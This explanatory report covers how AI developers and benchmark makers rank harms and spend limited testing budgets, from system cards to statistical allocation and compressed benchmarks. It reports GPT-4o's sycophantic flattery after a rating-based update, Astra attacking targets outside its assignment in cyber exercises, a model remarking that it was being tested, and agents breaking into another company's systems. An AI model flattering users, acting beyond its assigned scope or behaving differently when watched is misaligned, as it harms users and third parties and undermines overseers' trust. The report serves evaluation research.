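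The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports on three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI judged that Astra reached Critical, the framework's top level, in cybersecurity and High, the next level down, in biology and chemistry. It judged that Astra did not reach High in self-improvement.

Anthropic's main priorities are similar. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. It also has more than 60 pages on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend.

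Companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would address the risk through other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The companies apparently disagreed about whether persuasion could do enough damage, and whether a framework for severe risks was the right place for it.

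The table compares the harms that appear by name on four of these lists.

| Harm | EU Code's four risks | UK institute's agenda | NIST profile | OpenAI's tracked categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through self-improvement |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Partly, through false information | No |
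| Bias | No | No | Yes | No |
| Privacy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Environmental costs | No | No | Yes | No |

A "no" in the table means only that the harm isn't a named priority. OpenAI runs many tests outside its three tracked categories, and the EU's procedure can add other risks. But weapons and cyberattacks are on every list, so a developer following any one list would have a reason to test for those harms first. For the harms in the last three rows, only NIST's voluntary profile would give a developer that reason.

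### A benchmark built in stages

In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, defines 13 hazard categories and acknowledges that it supplies tests for only seven. It drew up the list over ten weeks, reviewing more than 25 existing lists and interviewing 12 experts from civil society.

| Tested in v0.5 | Defined but left for later |
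|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice |
| Non-violent crimes | Privacy |
| Sex-related crimes | Intellectual property |
| Child sexual exploitation | Elections |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Defamation |
| Suicide and self-harm | Sexual content |
| Hate | |

To make the list of 13, a category had to cover a harm that was widely recognised around the world as illegal, or that posed a heightened risk to society or to individuals. These criteria don't explain why the consortium tested those seven first. Vidgen and colleagues use election misinformation as an example of a risk to society and leaks of private information as an example of a risk to individuals, but elections and privacy are both among the six categories they postponed.

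Ease of testing is a more likely explanation. A grader can usually recognise encouragement of murder or self-harm from the answer alone. Grading defamation requires knowing whether a statement about a real person is false, grading privacy violations requires knowing whether the information was already public, and grading medical advice requires knowing medicine. Sexual content fits this explanation less well. It is easy to recognise, but whether it is harmful depends on the product and the user's age.

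Coverage is narrow even within the seven tested categories. The benchmark contains 43,090 prompts, but Vidgen and colleagues built them from templates, so it has fewer independent tests than prompts. They restricted the tests to adults chatting in English with a general assistant, in a Western European or North American context. The prompts represent three kinds of user: a typical adult, an unsophisticated person with malicious aims, and someone at risk of suicide or self-harm. None of the malicious users tries to trick the model into ignoring its safety training.

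The researchers also left specialist terms out of the prompts to make them safe to publish. They acknowledge that this makes the prompts less effective. The omission matters most for weapons, where a model might refuse a crude request but answer a technical one. They also lacked the resources to check whether models needlessly refused harmless requests.

The researchers disclosed these limits in a way that few developers do. They state that nobody should use v0.5 to assess a model's safety, and they anonymised the models they tested. For later use of the benchmark, they require anyone who publishes results to give the version number and to label results from retired versions as obsolete. A buyer can therefore tell that the score doesn't measure privacy.

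MLCommons released the full successor, AILuminate, in December 2024. It covers 12 categories, the original seven plus five of the six the consortium had postponed. Elections no longer have their own category. AILuminate has about 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps half of them secret so that developers can't train on them. The benchmark was first released in English, and MLCommons later added French.

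The postponement lasted less than a year, which is a good argument for working in stages. An early version with seven tests helped the consortium find problems before it built the rest. But staging works only if someone has the money to continue, and anyone who adopts the first stage in the meantime is limited to its choice of categories. AILuminate also kept the scope of the original list. The 13 categories concern harmful text in a conversation, so even testing all of them would not cover labour conditions, environmental damage or an agent that deletes someone's files.

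### What two current system cards emphasise

A system card shows how a developer ranked harms in practice. The table compares OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra with the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared less than three weeks later. Because a summary has less detail than a full card, the table indicates what each developer emphasized but not how much testing it did in total.

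| Harm | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5, executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Eight current in-house tests and outside testing | Assessed against thresholds for known and novel weapons |
| Chemical weapons | Judged by the biological tests | Assessed together with biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Several benchmarks, expert trials and outside testing | A separate group of evaluations |
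| Misalignment | A long section and outside testing | An overall judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low |
| Mental health | Simulated conversations | One result, similar to Claude Opus 5 |
| Elections and political balance | Absent from the opening overview | Brief results on both |
| Bias | Absent from the opening overview | Covered in a general statement about standard tests |

OpenAI opens its card with the seven most important points about the launch. They concern cyber capabilities, resistance to attacks, alignment, monitoring, and behaviour in workplaces and high-risk conversations. None is about bias, energy use or the people who label data. The list shows what the company most wants readers to notice, but the card may still cover subjects the list omits. Medical advice, for example, isn't on the list but has its own section.

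The depth of testing varies even more than the headings suggest. For one cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and had experts supervise it without offering ideas. In 29 hours, the model found unknown flaws and built a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. By contrast, the card's section on hallucinations describes one set of conversations in which users had reported errors. OpenAI says this set was chosen for difficult cases and can't show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

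Developers also rank harms within a category. OpenAI prioritizes biology over chemistry because a biological attack could be more severe, and it uses the biological results to judge both. All ten tests in its overview of the category, including two it is retiring, concern biology. This is sensible if OpenAI can run only one set of tests, but a model could improve in chemistry without improving in biology, and none of the ten tests would detect that. The Future of Life Institute noted a similar gap in chemistry testing for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

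Outside evaluators mostly follow the same order. At least five organisations tested Astra before release. Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could redirect it, SecureBio tested its biology skills, and Irregular tested its cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested for misalignment. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

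Ranking a harm highly doesn't guarantee that outsiders will test for it thoroughly. Apollo had three days to test Astra and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour weren't strong evidence either way, partly because time was short and partly because the model often remarked that it was being tested. The UK institute didn't finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

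METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 was similarly limited, with ten business days of access and five tasks (METR, 2026). METR asked whether using the model would now greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not assess the model's alignment or set out to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic reports in its summary that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. That is a fair use of the test, but the test does not independently confirm the card's other conclusions.

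Anthropic's summary also shows why brief results are useful. Compared with Claude Opus 5, the new model did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A card covering only the highest-ranked harm would have included the improvement but neither decline.

### A category added after the event

The best-documented case of a wrong ranking began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged doubtful decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

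OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in two posts, of which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) was the more detailed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. The results on its standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested they liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

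The trial with users couldn't have worked as a safety test, because it measured approval, and a more sycophantic model would have received more approval. The expert testers had the right information but no score to compare with the favourable numbers.

The risk was already known. OpenAI said it was already researching emotional reliance, in which people become unhealthily dependent on a chatbot, but had not made this work part of its release process. NIST had listed emotional entanglement with AI as a risk nine months earlier. Methods were therefore at least partly available, but OpenAI had ranked the category too low to test it before every release.

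The new tests took months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, in August 2025, measured sycophancy, but OpenAI said it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported on an updated model, developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says the update cut the number of responses that fell short of its own definition of a good response by 65% to 80%.

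For the addendum, OpenAI created separate test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, and used another language model to grade the responses. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, it had replaced fixed conversations in this area with simulated users who react to what the model writes. The newer tests also check every reply in a conversation, while the standard tests check only the last. These changes bring the tests closer to how dependence would develop, but a simulated user can't become dependent, and the tests can't show whether real users are better off.

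In a blog post that accompanied the addendum, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and count, so the estimate is rough.

If evaluators ranked harms by the worst possible incident, they would put emotional reliance well below biological weapons, and OpenAI's framework for severe risks would probably exclude it. Emotional reliance would have been near the top long before April 2025 if they had ranked harms by the number of people affected.

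Adding categories after an incident helps, but it favours harms that people notice. Flattery was obvious to users, who posted examples online within hours. If a model marks down someone's job application because of their name, that person will probably never find out, so there will be no public complaint to prompt evaluators to rank that harm higher.

### Catastrophic harms or present ones

Much of the disagreement about rankings is about whether catastrophic risks should come first. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

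The best argument for this order is that some harms can't be corrected after release. If a chatbot gives bad advice, people can complain, journalists can investigate, and the developer can fix the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Nobody can correct an engineered pandemic that way, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Tests before release are therefore most valuable for harms that society can't accept even once.

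Critics reply that the probabilities are guesses, and that a large enough hypothetical death toll can justify ranking almost any harm first. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that alarming benchmark scores don't always mean practical danger, though it is weak evidence about newer models. Critics also doubt that ordinary harms get corrected as easily as the argument requires, because many victims don't know a model was involved.

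Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote an influential paper on the dangers of large language models. In March 2023, they responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that attention to hypothetical future risks ignores harms from systems already in use, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression. On this view, evaluators should begin with harms that are already occurring.

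The most persuasive form of the argument concerns who gets hurt. None of the seven criteria in the example accounts for how a harm is distributed, so one that falls repeatedly on people with little money or power gets the same score as one spread evenly over the population. Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest what this can hide, since answers their grader considered safe for most people were rated unsafe for highly vulnerable people. Such harms will stay near the bottom of a ranking based on averages.

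Those who put catastrophes first can answer that a pandemic or an attack on a power grid would also hit poor and ill people hardest, and would leave no institutions able to compensate them. They can also point out that some of the dangers are no longer hypothetical. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, which many people in 2023 would have classed as a speculative risk. OpenAI built one of its tests for Astra after that incident.

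It is less clear that the two sets of harms compete for the same resources. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. That is good evidence about the public, but the people who set a developer's test budget may behave differently.

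Competition for money also depends on the kind of test. Written questions about stereotypes are so cheap that the high cost of a biology trial can't explain why they are left out. Long studies of real users can compete for money, because an organisation that pays for one may have to give up another. The dispute over priorities is therefore mostly about those studies, and about which results can delay a release.

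Others object to experts making the decision at all. Technical skill gives an evaluator no special authority over questions of value, such as how much worse a death is than years of humiliation, or whether a small chance of disaster matters more than certain damage to a minority. People who live with a harm also know things that evaluators don't. The workshops behind *DisaBench*, for example, led to tests that caught dangerous advice to disabled people, which a standard bias benchmark would miss.

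Evaluators who ask affected people to rank harms must decide whom to ask. An engineered pandemic would affect everyone, and no workshop can represent everyone. People from the same group also disagree, as *DisaBench*'s annotators did. A company can choose participants who are likely to endorse its plans and then describe the result as the public's view. Participants may also know no more than anyone else about how likely a cyberattack is.

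Supporters of participation can accept most of this and still want affected people to help set the weights. Experts would estimate how likely each harm is and how many people it would reach, and affected people would judge how much each kind of damage matters. In a related effort in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a model's behaviour. The participants didn't choose which harms to test, but the same method could produce weights. If the same harm came first under different groups' weights, an evaluator could prioritise it without resolving the wider dispute. Otherwise, publishing each group's ranking would at least show whose priorities the evaluator followed.

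## Ways to spread a limited budget and to make tests cheaper

Once evaluators have chosen weights for the harm categories, they can use a standard statistical rule, Neyman allocation, to divide their test prompts among the categories. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to split a fixed number of survey interviews between groups so that the overall result would be as precise as possible.

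### Neyman allocation

The aim is to estimate a weighted total of the failure rates. If category j has weight wⱼ, expected failure rate pⱼ and nⱼ prompts, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = Σ wⱼ² × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / nⱼ

The term p(1 − p) describes how much results vary from prompt to prompt. It is largest at a failure rate of 50%, and zero if the model always passes or always fails. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when each category gets prompts in proportion to:

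wⱼ × √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prompts for three categories.

| Category | Weight | Expected failure rate | w × √(p(1 − p)) | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 0.400 | 428 |
| Second | 1 | 5% | 0.218 | 233 |
| Third | 10 | 0.1% | 0.316 | 338 |

(The prompts add up to 999 because of rounding.) The third category gets more prompts than the second, even though its failures are 50 times rarer, because errors there count ten times as much.

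The rule gains little in this example, since an equal split would raise the variance by only about 6%. Rare failures can also still go undetected. If the third failure rate really is 0.1%, there is a 71% chance that none of the 338 prompts will produce a failure.

Gains on a real benchmark were also modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) sorted exam questions into groups and used a small model's uncertainty to guess where a larger model's results would vary most. Testing those groups more heavily cut the squared error to about 84% of the error from simple random sampling, but testing every group equally already cut it to 91%.

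If some tests cost more than others, the rule also divides by the square root of the cost per test, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim explain in *TS-Neyman* (2026). Suppose a test in the third category costs 25 times as much as one in the others, and the budget would pay for 1,000 of the cheaper tests. The categories then get about 182, 99 and 29 tests. The third gets far fewer than before but uses 72% of the money.

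The weights can affect the allocation more than anything else in the formula. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* weights failure rates by how often each category comes up in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Sexual content accounts for 5.93% and self-harm for 0.05%, so at equal failure rates Neyman allocation would give sexual content 119 times as many prompts. Weighting by frequency is reasonable for predicting how many failures will follow a release, but it doesn't account for how bad each one is.

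Neyman allocation is also designed for estimating a rate. An evaluator who only has to accept or reject a model update may do better with a different split, according to *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026).

### When nobody has measured the failure rate

Now suppose nobody has measured the third category, and the evaluator enters its failure rate as zero. The rule then gives the three categories 647, 353 and 0 prompts. Raising the third category's weight from ten to a million would not change this, because the weight is multiplied by a failure rate of zero. With no prompts to test the category, the evaluator finds no failures, so the next round of planning uses the same estimate of zero and the harm stays unmeasured.

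*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running a small pilot first, asking each question a few times to estimate how much the results vary, and then dividing the remaining budget according to Neyman's rule. But a small pilot can miss a category's failures entirely. With 20 prompts per category, the second category in the example, whose true failure rate is 5%, would show no failures 36% of the time and would then get no more prompts under Neyman's rule.

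Morikawa and colleagues simulated this problem with five groups of test items, with error rates from 2% to 35%. Rules that used the results of a tiny pilot without adjustment had 3.8 to 79 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, depending on the rule and the budget, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 times for an equal split. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites the same warning about tiny pilots from earlier statistical work. An evaluator who knows almost nothing about the failure rates should therefore split the tests equally rather than trust a handful of results.

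Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of tests per category, because a rule that optimises one average can neglect a small group that matters for safety or fairness. Evaluators can base the minimum on the failure rate they most want to rule out. Since 59 prompts without a failure rule out a rate above 5%, giving 59 to each of 40 categories would take 2,360 of the 12,000 prompts in the earlier example, leaving more than 9,600 for testing some categories in depth.

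Another remedy is a cautious prior, an assumption about the failure rate that the evaluator makes before testing and revises as results come in. If the evaluator assumes a 1% failure rate for the unmeasured category, that category gets 617 of the 1,000 prompts and the other two get 248 and 135. If the evaluator assumes 50%, the unmeasured category gets 890 and the other two get 71 and 39. Evaluators ought to publish the assumption because it largely determines the allocation.

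A prior also keeps the estimated failure rate from being zero just because a small pilot found no failures. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to a pilot of 20 prompts with no failures raises the estimate from 0% to 4.5%. Morikawa and colleagues use a more elaborate version that tracks the remaining uncertainty about each group's variation, and its error stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the same simulation.

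Evaluators can also screen everything with a short, cheap test and then test part of it in depth. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model. An automatic grader found no failures for 4,923 of the prompts. When they collected 150 more answers to every prompt, 790 of those 4,923 (16%) produced at least one failure. The overall failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, so the short test estimated the average well but missed about half of the prompts that produced failures.

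To see whether they could have found these prompts more cheaply, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the first five answers and the wording of the prompts. The program ranked the clean prompts by how likely they were to fail. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with an expected 10% in a random tenth. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well, so evaluators don't need a sophisticated program. But an evaluator who tested only the top tenth would have missed about three quarters of the hidden failures.

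Some of the 790 may also be grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, a prompt with 150 harmless answers would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one flag. A person would need to read the flagged answers before anyone treated those prompts as dangerous.

### Choosing the next test from the results so far

Adaptive methods drop the fixed plan and use each result to choose the next test. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on an AI agent that handles airline customer service. They used 70 scenarios from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. Their method is a form of Thompson sampling, an old technique for choosing between options whose payoffs are uncertain:

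1. Give each scenario an impact score before testing. Scenarios that call for an irreversible action get 5, those that change a booking and involve payment or confirmation get 4, other changes get 3, and simple look-ups get 1.
2. Describe what is known about each scenario's failure rate with a probability distribution. At the start, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.
3. Draw one plausible failure rate at random from each distribution and multiply it by the impact score.
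4. Run the scenario with the highest product.
5. Update that scenario's distribution with the result and go back to step 3.

The random draw keeps the method from dropping a scenario too early. A scenario with one pass still has a wide distribution, so the rate drawn from it will sometimes be high enough to earn another test, though high draws become rare after ten passes.

The full version also uses results from some scenarios to predict failures in others. After every test, it fits a model that predicts failure from features such as whether the task involves a payment or a change of date. For each scenario, the prediction counts as much as two imaginary tests. Suppose the prediction is 50%, and a cancellation with impact 5 has failed in two of three tests. The distribution of its failure rate then has a mean of 4/7, or 57%, and the average product of impact and failure rate is 2.9. A look-up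 with impact 1 cannot score above 1, even if it always fails.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recorded 824 trials of an agent based on GPT-4o, between six and 17 per scenario, and replayed them in 30 random orders instead of running new tests for each method. Each method chose which scenario to draw from next. They measured the total impact of the failures each method found and compared it with the highest total possible if all the results were known in advance.

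| Method | How it chooses | 50 tests | 300 tests | 700 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Fixed rotation | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | Pure chance | 23.9% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Failure rate | Highest observed rate | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Simple risk rule | Impact × observed rate | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | Impact × random draw | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| With scenario features | As above, plus predictions | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

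With 50 tests, the full method found 3.5 times as much weighted failure as uniform testing. The simple risk rule, which an evaluator could run in a spreadsheet, was only four points behind, so most of that gain doesn't require the full method. At 300 tests, Thompson sampling was clearly better than the simple rule, which kept exploring at a fixed rate of 10% regardless of earlier results.

Uniform testing used 34% of its budget on the 24 of 70 scenarios where the agent never failed, compared with 2.8% for the full method at 50 tests. Some of that effort was wasted, but some may have produced useful evidence, because each of these scenarios had only six to 17 trials. Having no failures in six trials is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, and even 17 trials without a failure are compatible with a rate as high as 16%.

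The reported gain also depends on what counts as a discovery. The paper's cost figures imply that the full method found about 44 failures in 50 tests, compared with about 22 for uniform testing. The rest of the gain came from choosing scenarios with higher impact scores. Repeated failures of the same scenario count each time, so a method can score well by rerunning a few broken scenarios. A developer who wants to fix the agent would learn more from 20 different failures than from 44 that share one cause. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

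The agent also failed often in this experiment, in roughly 42% of trials, so a few tests usually revealed which scenarios it handled badly. If every scenario failed once in 1,000 runs, the first 50 tests would almost certainly all pass, and the method would have no failures to use.

The method can't find a failure in a scenario that nobody wrote, and it will rarely test a scenario whose impact is scored too low. For example, if an agent answered a simple look-up by reading out another passenger's booking, it would breach that passenger's privacy but change no records, so the rule would give the scenario the lowest score. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario with few tests as "verified safe".

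Adaptive testing also has practical drawbacks. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, that choosing tests one after another takes longer than running them all at once, which matters to a developer with a few days before release. Each model is also given different tests, so results are harder to compare and reproduce. And because adaptive methods are designed to find failures, the share of failed tests greatly overstates the model's failure rate unless the evaluator corrects for how the tests were chosen.

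### Smaller benchmarks

Another way to save money is compression, which means running only part of a benchmark and estimating the full result. It works because many questions test much the same thing, and models that fail one tend to fail the others. In a common method, researchers group questions that earlier models tended to pass or fail together and keep one question from each group. A new model answers only the kept questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its question's group.

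Evaluators can greatly shorten sets of written questions. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking the models in nearly the same order. Another project reduced MMLU from 14,000 exam questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. *Zipbench* (2026) reduced SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 4,326 questions to 274, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

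Harm benchmarks can also be shortened. *SoSBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse dangerous requests in six scientific fields, with 500 requests per field. A random selection of 50 per field ranked models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. But the short version supports much weaker safety claims. If a model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate in each field would be 5.8% with the short version, compared with 0.6% with the full set.

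Agent benchmarks shrink much less. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight of them and proposed keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. Tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails say little about which agent is better, for the same reason that p(1 − p) is small at both ends. In the seven benchmarks with enough tasks in that range, the filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks. That makes a benchmark roughly two to three times smaller. (The Hugging Face article gives a range of 2 to 3.5.)

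Agent benchmarks are harder to compress partly because they are small. Cutting 99% of a 14,000-question set still leaves 140 questions, but many agent benchmarks have only 45 to 300 tasks in total. Each task's result also depends on luck and on the scaffold, so a small subset gives a noisy estimate. The evaluator also still has to pay for every step of the tasks that remain.

Someone first has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark to make the filter usable, and about 15 to make it stable. The method didn't work on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, because only four of its 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

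### Rankings and rare failures

All these methods are designed to preserve rankings or average scores. Ndzomga found that predicted rankings stayed accurate when agents used new software, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across checks, but predictions of the actual scores became much worse. He says the filter is unsuitable for claims about an agent's absolute capability, and saying that an agent is safe enough is also an absolute claim.

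For harm tests, the filter would remove the tasks that reveal rare but serious failures. Suppose agents handle a task safely 98% of the time and delete a customer's files in the other 2%. The filter would drop the task because nearly every agent passes, even though no other task can reveal the failure.

Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, measured how much is lost by running fewer tests. Their benchmark tests what agents do with stored information in 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks, including forgotten rules and leaks between users. They ran five small models and compared ways of choosing 24 of the 120 episodes. The best selections ranked the models almost exactly as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.975. But they scored at most 0.32 for coverage of failures, compared with 0.20 for random selection and 1 for the full benchmark.

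Even when the 24 episodes were spread evenly over the five risks, the subset usually failed to identify both of the two weakest models. With about five episodes per risk, the result depends too much on which episodes are drawn. One model broke a rule in two of the 24 episodes on forgotten rules, and a random five of those episodes would miss both failures 62% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues built a selector that aims to preserve the ranking, all five risks and the weakest models. It succeeded on all three, but they tested it on the same five models whose results they had used to choose the episodes. When they held one model out, 20 of the 24 chosen episodes concerned conflicting information, which left four for the other four risks. With only five small models, the study can't establish how well any selector would work on a new model. It does give good reason to doubt that episodes that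 rank models accurately will also capture the rare failures.

A developer could reasonably use a short version for daily checks during training and the full version before release. The staged method Flash-HELM similarly runs a cheap test first, then uses detailed tests on the leading models because people who read rankings care most about the top. A safety evaluator would do better to use the detailed tests where the cheap test found problems or was too small to detect them.

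### Tests that models write and grade

Compression reduces the number of answers an evaluator needs, while automation reduces the human work of writing prompts and judging the answers. Rauh and colleagues describe how a model can produce thousands of prompts after a short instruction or a little extra training. If a new harm appears, the evaluator can change the instruction the same day. Automation also reduces the amount of disturbing material people have to read.

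Using a model to write tests saves the most for harms that show up directly in text, such as insults or dangerous instructions. It can't replace a study of how people behave after months of using a chatbot. A model also tends to produce attacks similar to those in its training data. If the developer uses closely related models to write and take the test, the test may miss a flaw they share and make the tested model look safer than it is. Rauh and colleagues add that companies update their models, so an outsider may be unable to repeat a test that a model wrote last year.

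Automatic graders are easier to check than test writers, because a person can judge the same answers. One of the two researchers in the hidden-failure study graded 200 answers without seeing the automatic labels. The grader's labels matched the researcher's on 80% of them. It flagged 76% of the answers the researcher considered failures, and the researcher agreed with 81% of its failure labels. Agreement can be lower in other languages, as it was for a Hausa test that Onuoha and colleagues audited.

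Grading by fixed rules also produces errors. Jiang and colleagues used a program instead of a model grader to compare each action with the expected one. In 20 of the 120 episodes, they had written the expected answer in a form that no model produced in full, so the program counted correct actions as failures. Correcting this changed 39 of 600 results, or 6.5%.

Evaluators can correct a cheap grader with a small human sample. Ling and colleagues describe several methods that follow the same basic steps. The grader scores all the answers, people score a random few, and the evaluator adjusts the total by the average difference:

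corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate) on the sample

Suppose a grader flags 9.5% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 200 of them and find 20 failures. The grader flagged 19 of those 200, and 15 were real failures, so it missed five and raised four false alarms. The corrected rate is 9.5% + (10% − 9.5%) = 10%. Its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the 200 human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the grader would take roughly another 200 human labels. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the 9,800 answers that people didn't check.

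The correction fails for rare harms. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing one, so people can't use it to estimate how many the grader misses. False alarms also far outnumber real cases. A grader that catches three quarters of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 108 of 10,000 answers, and only seven or eight would be harmful. People can read 108 answers in an afternoon and discard the false alarms. Finding the two or three harmful answers that the grader missed would mean reading the other 9,892, or a large sample of them.

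### Translation and transcription

Translation lets an evaluator reuse a set of English prompts in dozens of languages without paying native speakers to write new ones. Translated prompts can reveal real problems, as the machine-translated HarmBench requests did. But they reflect the concerns of the people who wrote the originals, so they won't include a local fraud scheme or an insult that exists only in the other language.

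Translation quality also varies between languages, as Onuoha and colleagues found for Hausa and Swahili. A harmless reply to a poorly translated prompt is weak evidence that the model is safe, but usable instructions for a weapon are a real failure even if the prompt was badly translated. A translated test is therefore a good first screen, and native speakers should check the prompts before anyone cites harmless replies as evidence of safety.

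Some compression methods avoid even the need to translate tests. Ling and colleagues mention work that uses scores in some languages to help predict scores in others. This assumes that scores in different languages are related in the same way for a new model as for earlier ones. Said and Sani's results for Hausa give reason to doubt this assumption, so evaluators should test at least a sample in every language they make claims about.

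Evaluators can grade speech and images with any text grader they already have if they first convert the material to text. Rauh and colleagues describe the usual methods, in which one program transcribes speech, another captions pictures, and evaluators split videos into still images. A transcript of a spoken answer that gives instructions for a crime loses little that matters to the grade.

For other harms, the transcript leaves out the harmful part. A sarcastic tone can turn an innocent sentence into mockery, and a transcript doesn't show whether a voice was cloned. A caption may describe a picture and a text correctly without conveying what they mean together. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the text "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people.

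The transcribing program also adds errors, which can affect some groups more than others. Speech recognition is less accurate for some dialects, so a test of whether a voice assistant treats speakers equally may partly measure the transcriber's errors. A captioning program that describes anyone on a motorcycle as a man would distort a test of gender bias in images. Rauh and colleagues describe these errors but don't estimate how often they occur. An evaluator can estimate their effect by having people grade a random sample of the original recordings or pictures and comparing those grades with the ones given to the transcripts or captions.

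### Sharing results and dividing the work

Many evaluators pay for tests that someone else has already run. The Hugging Face article describes a developer that runs an agent benchmark, a university group that repeats part of it, an auditor that tests the versions it cares about, and a journalist who checks the ranking. Each pays the full price because the others published only a final score. If they had published every answer and grade, the next group could have spent its money on new tests.

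Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for such records. It includes programs that convert results from widely used testing software, and a public repository with results from dozens of contributors. Shared records also make compression possible. Ndzomga could carry out his study only because two leaderboards had published the outcome of every task for every agent, and he asks the people who run other benchmarks to publish these outcomes in a single file.

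According to the article, using each expensive result twice would save more money than all compression techniques combined. Its figures only partly support this. Using a result twice halves the cost, but compression saves at least as much on agent benchmarks. The claim is more convincing for benchmarks that no general method can shrink, such as those in which agents train new models.

Reuse also has drawbacks. If everyone relies on one run, they all inherit its mistakes, which may go unnoticed until a second group repeats the work. Publishing the prompts lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. Records of successful attacks or advice on weapons may be too dangerous to publish, so sharing works least well for some of the harms that evaluators rank highest.

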